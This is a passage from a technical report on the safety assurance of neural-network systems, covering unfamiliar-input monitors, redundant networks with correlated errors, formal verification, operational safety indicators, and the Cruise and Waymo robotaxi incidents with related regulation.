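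One method tunes the monitor to recognise unfamiliar inputs using only the original training data. Developers train several copies of the network, each without some of the categories, and tune the monitor to flag the missing categories as unfamiliar. One copy of a street-scene network might be trained without bicycles, for example. This worked better than other methods that need no extra data, at least for monitors with many settings to tune. But the same people collected the bicycle images in the same way as the rest, so those images may be a poor substitute for images of things nobody thought to photograph.

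To establish a monitor's detection rate before deployment, a team would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar things the system will meet. With such a sample, it could add the images to the training data, and they would no longer be unfamiliar. The team can measure false alarms more directly by driving ordinary routes, though SMIRK's results suggest that these drives should include many different people. A benchmark detection rate is useful for rejecting a bad monitor, but it shouldn't be used in a fault tree as the probability that the monitor will detect an unfamiliar input in operation.

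### Redundant networks and shared errors

Another way to catch an error is to ask several networks. ISO/IEC's technical report on functional safety and AI includes redundant learned components with a vote among its suggested designs, according to Flehmig and colleagues. Suppose three networks classify each object as a pedestrian or not, each is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the system follows the majority. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two networks are wrong is

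3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03 percent, about 34 times better than one network.

Now suppose a fifth of each network's errors occur on objects that defeat all three. These shared errors happen 0.2 percent of the time, and voting can't remove any of them. The other errors, 0.8 percent for each network, are still independent. The majority is then wrong with a probability of about

0.002 + 3 × 0.008² ≈ 0.0022

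or 0.22 percent, which is less than five times better than one network. Adding two more networks with the same shared errors would reduce this only to about 0.20 percent. Once such common-mode failures dominate, engineers gain more by reducing the shared errors than by adding voters.

The voting rule also affects the rates of misses and false alarms. If the car brakes whenever any one of the three networks reports a pedestrian, it misses only the people whom all three miss. That is one in a million if the errors are independent, and again about 0.2 percent with the shared errors. However, false alarms rise from 1 percent to between 2 and 3 percent.

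Engineers learned from an experiment on ordinary software not to assume that separately written programs fail independently. In the experiment, published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but in 1,255 cases more than one failed, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The students had not copied each other, but different people made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder.

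Networks have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on the same public data, with the same labels and similar designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore not make their errors independent. The 60 percent figure covers only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, so it can't replace the one-fifth in the pedestrian example.

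A team can measure how many errors its own networks share. If two networks each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once. If they miss 20 of the same pedestrians, a fifth of each network's errors are shared. The team should make this comparison separately for each scenario, since the overlap at dusk may be much larger than the average. Training the networks on different data would probably reduce the overlap, and giving them different kinds of sensor would probably reduce it further.

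### Proving properties of a network

Tests show how a network responds to particular inputs, while formal verification aims to prove how it responds to every input in a given range, including untested ones.

Many networks consist of neurons that add up weighted inputs and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 2*a* − *b*), where *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 0.9. A verification program can pass such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the range of the final output excludes the dangerous values, this proves that the network cannot produce them from inputs in the given ranges. The ranges usually become too wide after a few layers, because the program treats neurons as unrelated when they depend on the same inputs. It then has to split the problem into cases, according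 to whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. For 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, but a good program avoids nearly all of them.

The best-known early result came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes close. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of advice. Each has 300 hidden neurons, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verification program called Reluplex and used it on these networks. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead within a certain distance and approaching. They also found an input for which one network violated a different property.

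Such a proof is useful to a safety engineer because the inputs are physical quantities, so the engineer can write down which advice would be dangerous. For a camera network, nobody can write a formula that picks out all images containing a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take one image *x* that the network classifies correctly, and prove that the answer stays the same for every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount *ε*:

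if |*x*′ − *x*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel, then *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*)

where *f* is the network's answer. This rules out the kind of invisible change that turned a school bus into an ostrich for AlexNet, but only around the images that the team has checked. If the woman in the dark coat takes one step, many pixels change by far more than *ε*, and the proof no longer applies. Nor does robustness imply correctness. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust.

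Many neural networks are not robust even to small changes in their inputs. The National Academies report that accuracy under small, deliberate changes has not risen much above 70 percent on a well-established benchmark. They also judge that methods for proving robustness cover only very restricted kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

Verification programs have improved much since Reluplex. Researchers have compared them in a yearly competition since 2020, and some can now prove local robustness for image classifiers with millions of parameters. Whether a proof succeeds depends on the network's size, how developers trained it, and the size of *ε*. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues still considered the methods unable to handle the networks in many industrial applications. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million parameters, compared with 2,290 for the runway-alignment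 network. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which Bloomfield and Rushby call speculative, would extend such guarantees to AI much more generally.

Researchers have tried to make the proofs more meaningful by replacing arbitrary pixel changes with realistic ones. DeepCert, a tool proposed by Paterson and colleagues, models fog with a formula whose density can be adjusted. It can prove that the network classifies every image in the verification set correctly up to a certain density, which the team can compare with the fog it expects on the road. Fog density describes the hazard much better than *ε* does. But the proof applies only to fog produced by the formula, so the team still needs real foggy images to check that the formula resembles fog.

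Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to draw the camera image for any position and heading of the aircraft, and joined it to their runway controller. The combined network's inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, so the researchers could analyse whether the aircraft stays on the runway. The result covers every image that the second network can draw, but no others. If that network leaves out the marking beside the runway that caused a related controller to fail, the proof does not cover that failure.

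## Repeating the steps in operation

Training data, monitors and proofs mostly deal with situations that people anticipated before release. Because the system also encounters unanticipated situations in service, its operator has to keep identifying, assessing and mitigating risks for as long as the system runs.

### Why the first hazard table goes out of date

Some hazards appear only when many copies of a system operate at once. When one of Waymo's driverless taxis reaches a traffic signal without power, it treats the junction as a four-way stop and sometimes requests confirmation from a person in a remote assistance centre before proceeding. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, this worked for several hours. From about 5 pm, according to Waymo, the cars sent far more requests than usual, and replies slowed while the cars waited. A test with one car at one dark signal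 would have shown a sensible, cautious response but not the hazard, which came from a whole fleet needing the same staff at once.

Conditions also change gradually in ways that produce no error message. For example, electric scooters become popular, a camera lens clouds with age, or other drivers learn that a driverless car always gives way and start to cut in front of it.

Developers also introduce changes. Retraining a network on new images of scooters can alter how it classifies a wheelchair. Updating one component can also disrupt an unchanged one, and in 2025 such an update led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

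### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for companies to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case, which is the structured argument that the system is safe enough. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, and so is every part of the argument that depends on it.

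Suppose the safety case for a driverless fleet claims that the neural network misses a pedestrian in the car's path at most once in 10,000 hours of driving, and that a separate guard catches 99 percent of these misses. If the network only just meets this claim, a fleet that drives 50,000 hours a week would hit someone about once every 20 weeks. Collisions are too rare and too harmful to serve as the warning, so the team counts the guard's interventions, which are about a hundred times as common. The team should expect about five interventions a week.

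The actual number varies by chance. If the interventions are independent, the probability of exactly *k* in a week is

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

where *m* is the expected number. The team can use this to compare thresholds:

| Weekly count that raises an alert | Chance of an alert if the rate is as claimed | If the rate has doubled | If the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% | 78% | 98% |
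| 11 or more | 1.4% | 42% | 88% |

A threshold of 8 gives a false alarm every seven or eight weeks, but usually reveals a doubling within a week or two. A threshold of 11 gives a false alarm about every 17 months and takes two or three weeks to reveal a doubling. The team might use both, with an engineer reviewing the recordings at 8 and the company treating the claim as broken at 11.

The company should decide in advance how it will respond, because restricting a service costs money and managers will be tempted to explain the figure away. In this example, the team has one day to sort the interventions by scenario and software version. If nine of the eleven happened at dusk after Monday's update, the team restores the previous version. If it finds no pattern, it lowers the speed limit for the whole fleet until it finds one.

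The count leaves out every pedestrian whom both the network and the guard miss. If the guard's sensor deteriorates, the count falls, which looks like an improvement. A week with no interventions should therefore also raise an alert, since the probability of such a week is only 0.7 percent at the expected rate. The team also needs evidence from outside the car, such as police reports, complaints and footage from other people's cameras.

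### From a near miss to a tested fix

Suppose the guard brakes for a man on an electric scooter, and nobody is hurt. The team saves the recording, the software version and any messages to remote staff. It finds that the network classified him as a pedestrian and predicted that he would move at walking pace. The team adds a row to the hazard table for fast-moving people whom the network classifies as pedestrians, including skateboarders and roller skaters.

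The team can now base its assessment on fleet data. If the cars meet scooter riders 2,000 times a week and the guard intervenes in 1 of every 500 encounters, scooters alone account for four of the five interventions that the safety case allows each week. The team makes the cars slow down near scooters as a temporary measure, then collects images and retrains the network.

Regression tests must also check whether retraining has introduced new failures, by repeating cases that earlier versions have already faced. Suppose the old network missed 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The update may have fixed 50 misses and introduced 30 others. If eight of the new misses are children beside parked cars, the risk may have gone up even though the error rate has gone down. A sensible rule is to reject any update that introduces misses in the most dangerous scenarios, whatever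 its effect on the overall error rate.

People in recordings can't react to what the new version does, but developers can use simulation to test this. They can also run the new version in real cars without letting it control them, to see where its decisions differ from the old version's. They then release it to a few cars before the rest. The scooter incident stays in the test set permanently, along with variations in speed, light and clothing, because passing the original recording shows only that the network now handles that one incident.

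### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned:

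| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters a crosswalk ahead. The taxi keeps accelerating because it predicts that she will leave its lane in time |
| −2.9 | A human-driven car in the next lane hits her, in view of the taxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and registers a side impact |
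| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, after detecting that a wheel is slipping |

Cruise's cars pulled over after many kinds of collision because a car that stays in the road after a minor bump can obstruct traffic or cause another crash. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), whether a car pulled over or stayed put depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over. The industry calls the intended result a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk.

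The investigation found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software had lost track of her just before the impact, and it had no rule against moving after a pedestrian vanished in front of the car.

The taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff seem to have understood the situation almost at once, but the taxi was already moving when they connected. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that a car should wait for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian. Waiting would have been a much simpler safeguard than recognising the pedestrian's legs, and it would probably have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact. The hazard table would also need new rows for slow and wrong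 answers from remote staff.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to reassess the hazard. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, if each of the 950 vehicles covered by the recall drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Cruise paused driverless operation on 26 October. It then changed the collision detection software so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances, and installed the update first on test cars with human supervisors.

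The fix changed collision detection, which did not address Koopman's other criticisms that the taxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk, failed to foresee the first collision and braked late. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency examined 2,759 reports from Cruise. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision, three of them with injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business, so nobody knows how well the fix would have worked in driverless service.

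The loop also depends on people passing on what they know. The remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and Cruise's crisis team did not realize the car had dragged the woman until early the next morning. Cruise then failed to volunteer this to regulators. The commissioned investigation attributed the order suspending Cruise's service to the company's handling of regulators.

### The school-bus violations of 2025 and 2026

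In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a long-standing feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software in some cars waiting for a school bus determined that they were in its way, and the cars moved.

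Neither part was obviously dangerous on its own. Getting out of a bus's way is usually right, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. A regression test of the new prediction method could have caught the problem before release only if it had included stopped school buses and checked what the whole car did, not just how accurate the predictions were.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and found the cause, which is roughly how an indicator is meant to work. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a similar incident. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue an urgent fix, installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions related to the behaviour.

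Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" before the rollout but does not give the number of encounters, the scenarios or the pass mark. Waymo tested again in early December, after every car had the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, in School Transportation News, reports that the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and that Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Even if the cars had made 200 correct stops in that time, the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests would only show a failure rate below 1.5 percent. A car park also lacks the traffic of a real bus stop. A district official said two or three more violations followed.

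Violations had continued during the rollout. In a letter to Waymo, the school district, Austin ISD (2025), counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that the updates were in place, and in one a student was still in the road. Some of these five may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix, but later cases can't be explained that way. The total reached 24 by mid-January 2026, and Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets in March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) describes another violation on 25 March.

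One of the January cases had a different cause. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

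The November fix may have worked as Waymo intended, since the car did stop. But it removed only one cause of the car failing to stay stopped, and a child's safety depends on preventing all of them. A control diagram of the kind used in STPA would have included the remote agent, and an analyst would list a wrong answer from the agent among the first unsafe actions. A better design might require the agent to look at a clear view of the stop arm, or prevent one person's answer from overriding the car's own evidence.

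The fix, together with later updates, probably reduced violations. Austin had about 1.5 a week up to 20 November, then six over the next 15 weeks or so, about 0.4 a week. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). At 0.4 a week, Austin alone would have had about eight violations in the roughly 20 school weeks since then, so zero is very unlikely to be luck. However, this figure comes from Waymo and would not include violations that no camera recorded.

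On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had fixed the defect, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the fix complete. The Austin figures alone don't support this, because 19 of the roughly 26 violations there came before 20 November. NHTSA is presumably counting other incidents too.

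The published counts also don't show how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped school buses. Human drivers illegally pass Austin's school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, but there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for the measures Waymo uses to judge safety, the role of remote staff and the procedures that can lead to grounding the fleet. With the number of encounters, Waymo could express its claim as a failure rate and set a threshold for it.

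### What the law requires after release

American road safety law mostly works after the event, through investigations and recalls. In the European Union, Article 9 of the AI Act makes the loop itself a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. It defines risk management as a continuous, iterative process that runs through the system's whole life, with regular review and updating. The provider has to:

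- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- evaluate the risks that may arise in intended use and in foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that emerge from monitoring data once the system is on the market;
- adopt measures against these risks and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Other articles require a monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if the system may have caused a death.

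The original law set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for listed high-risk uses, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on an amendment that changes these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own safety legislation. Future rules under that legislation must take the Act's requirements into account. A robotaxi company therefore can't rely on Article 9 to define its duties, although the same loop would suit it well.

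Repeated updates create a problem for regulators who approve a particular version of a product. A manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place for months if every retrained model needs new approval, but if none does, the product in use may soon differ greatly from the approved one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans, which Congress gave a legal basis in 2022. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device and can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

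In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines, provided that the new version finds at least 93 percent of cases in a separate test set and does no worse than the old version on any existing machine. If a retrained version finds 95 percent overall but does worse than the old one on portable machines, the manufacturer has to keep the old version. The plan would not cover using the network to detect tumours, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

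Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that keeps learning after release changes in ways the provider planned and documented for the original assessment. Both approaches work best for changes whose side effects the manufacturer can foresee. Even with strict targets for predicting other vehicles' movements, a plan for Waymo's new prediction method might have allowed the release that drove past school buses, unless the test protocol had included buses.

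Recall data suggest that the early period of use deserves particular attention. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee, Patel and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of the devices to 182 recalls, about 43 percent of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, which supports testing on patients before release, although these devices may differ from validated ones in other ways.

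These numbers don't measure how often the AI is wrong. A recall can concern a cable or ordinary software, and a gradual loss of accuracy may never lead to a recall. Adverse-event reports have the same weakness. A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Babic, Cohen and colleagues found that a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports on AI devices in the FDA's database, and that the reporting system was poorly suited to problems such as a change in the patient population. A physician who sees one missed tumour has little reason to suspect that the network now misses more of them than it did last year. A hospital would have to compare the network's outputs with later diagnoses to find out.

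### Is it acceptable to learn from operation?

Learning from operation means that members of the public encounter some hazards before engineers do. The children at Austin's bus stops bear this risk, although they gain little from a taxi service. School districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked Waymo not to offer rides when children are travelling to and from school, according to Education Week (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service at these times because it considered its fixes sufficient.

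Defenders of staged release reply that waiting also causes harm, because people travel with human drivers in the meantime. They can add that a repair reaches the whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. Waymo's repair reached over 3,000 cars in 12 days. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company as saying it has 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

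A rough calculation supports this reply. The hours in Austin's request add up to about a sixth of the year. Suppose Waymo's cars drove a million miles a month in the city, spread evenly over the day, and human drivers took over the trips in those hours. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do, so the restriction would cause roughly one extra injury crash every two months. At the rate seen since the fix, it would prevent three or four school-bus violations in the same period. The restriction would reduce injury crashes overall only if more than a quarter of such violations ended with an injured child, and none of the first 25 or so did.

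The calculation counts a bruised passenger and a dead child as one injury crash each, and it ignores who bears the risk. It also compares only a full suspension with no restriction at all. Waymo could have kept its cars off streets with bus stops at pick-up times, or made them wait until the bus had left, with much less disruption to the service. It has used temporary restrictions for other hazards. After problems in construction zones in 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had begun installing new software, according to an NHTSA recall report (2026). It also tightened its weather limits while it was still developing a remedy for problems on flooded roads, according to an NHTSA recall notice (2026). Waymo had a reasonable case for keeping the service running, but a weak one for running it near school buses without an extra restriction, especially once violations had continued after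 the fix.

Staged release also protects the public less against rare faults than its defenders suggest. Waymo's Austin fleet averaged 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, a trial on 5 percent of the cars would have produced about one every 13 weeks, so a short trial would probably have found none. The repair also has to be prompt. Waymo finished installing its first fix eight weeks after the first known event, but the last reported violation came six months after that event.

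The severity of the worst outcome also limits the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing for new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where failure would be irreversible or too serious for society. A chemical plant operator, for example, can't justify an untested shutdown system by promising to repair it after an explosion. For such systems, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses and early warnings, so that people can act before anything fails.
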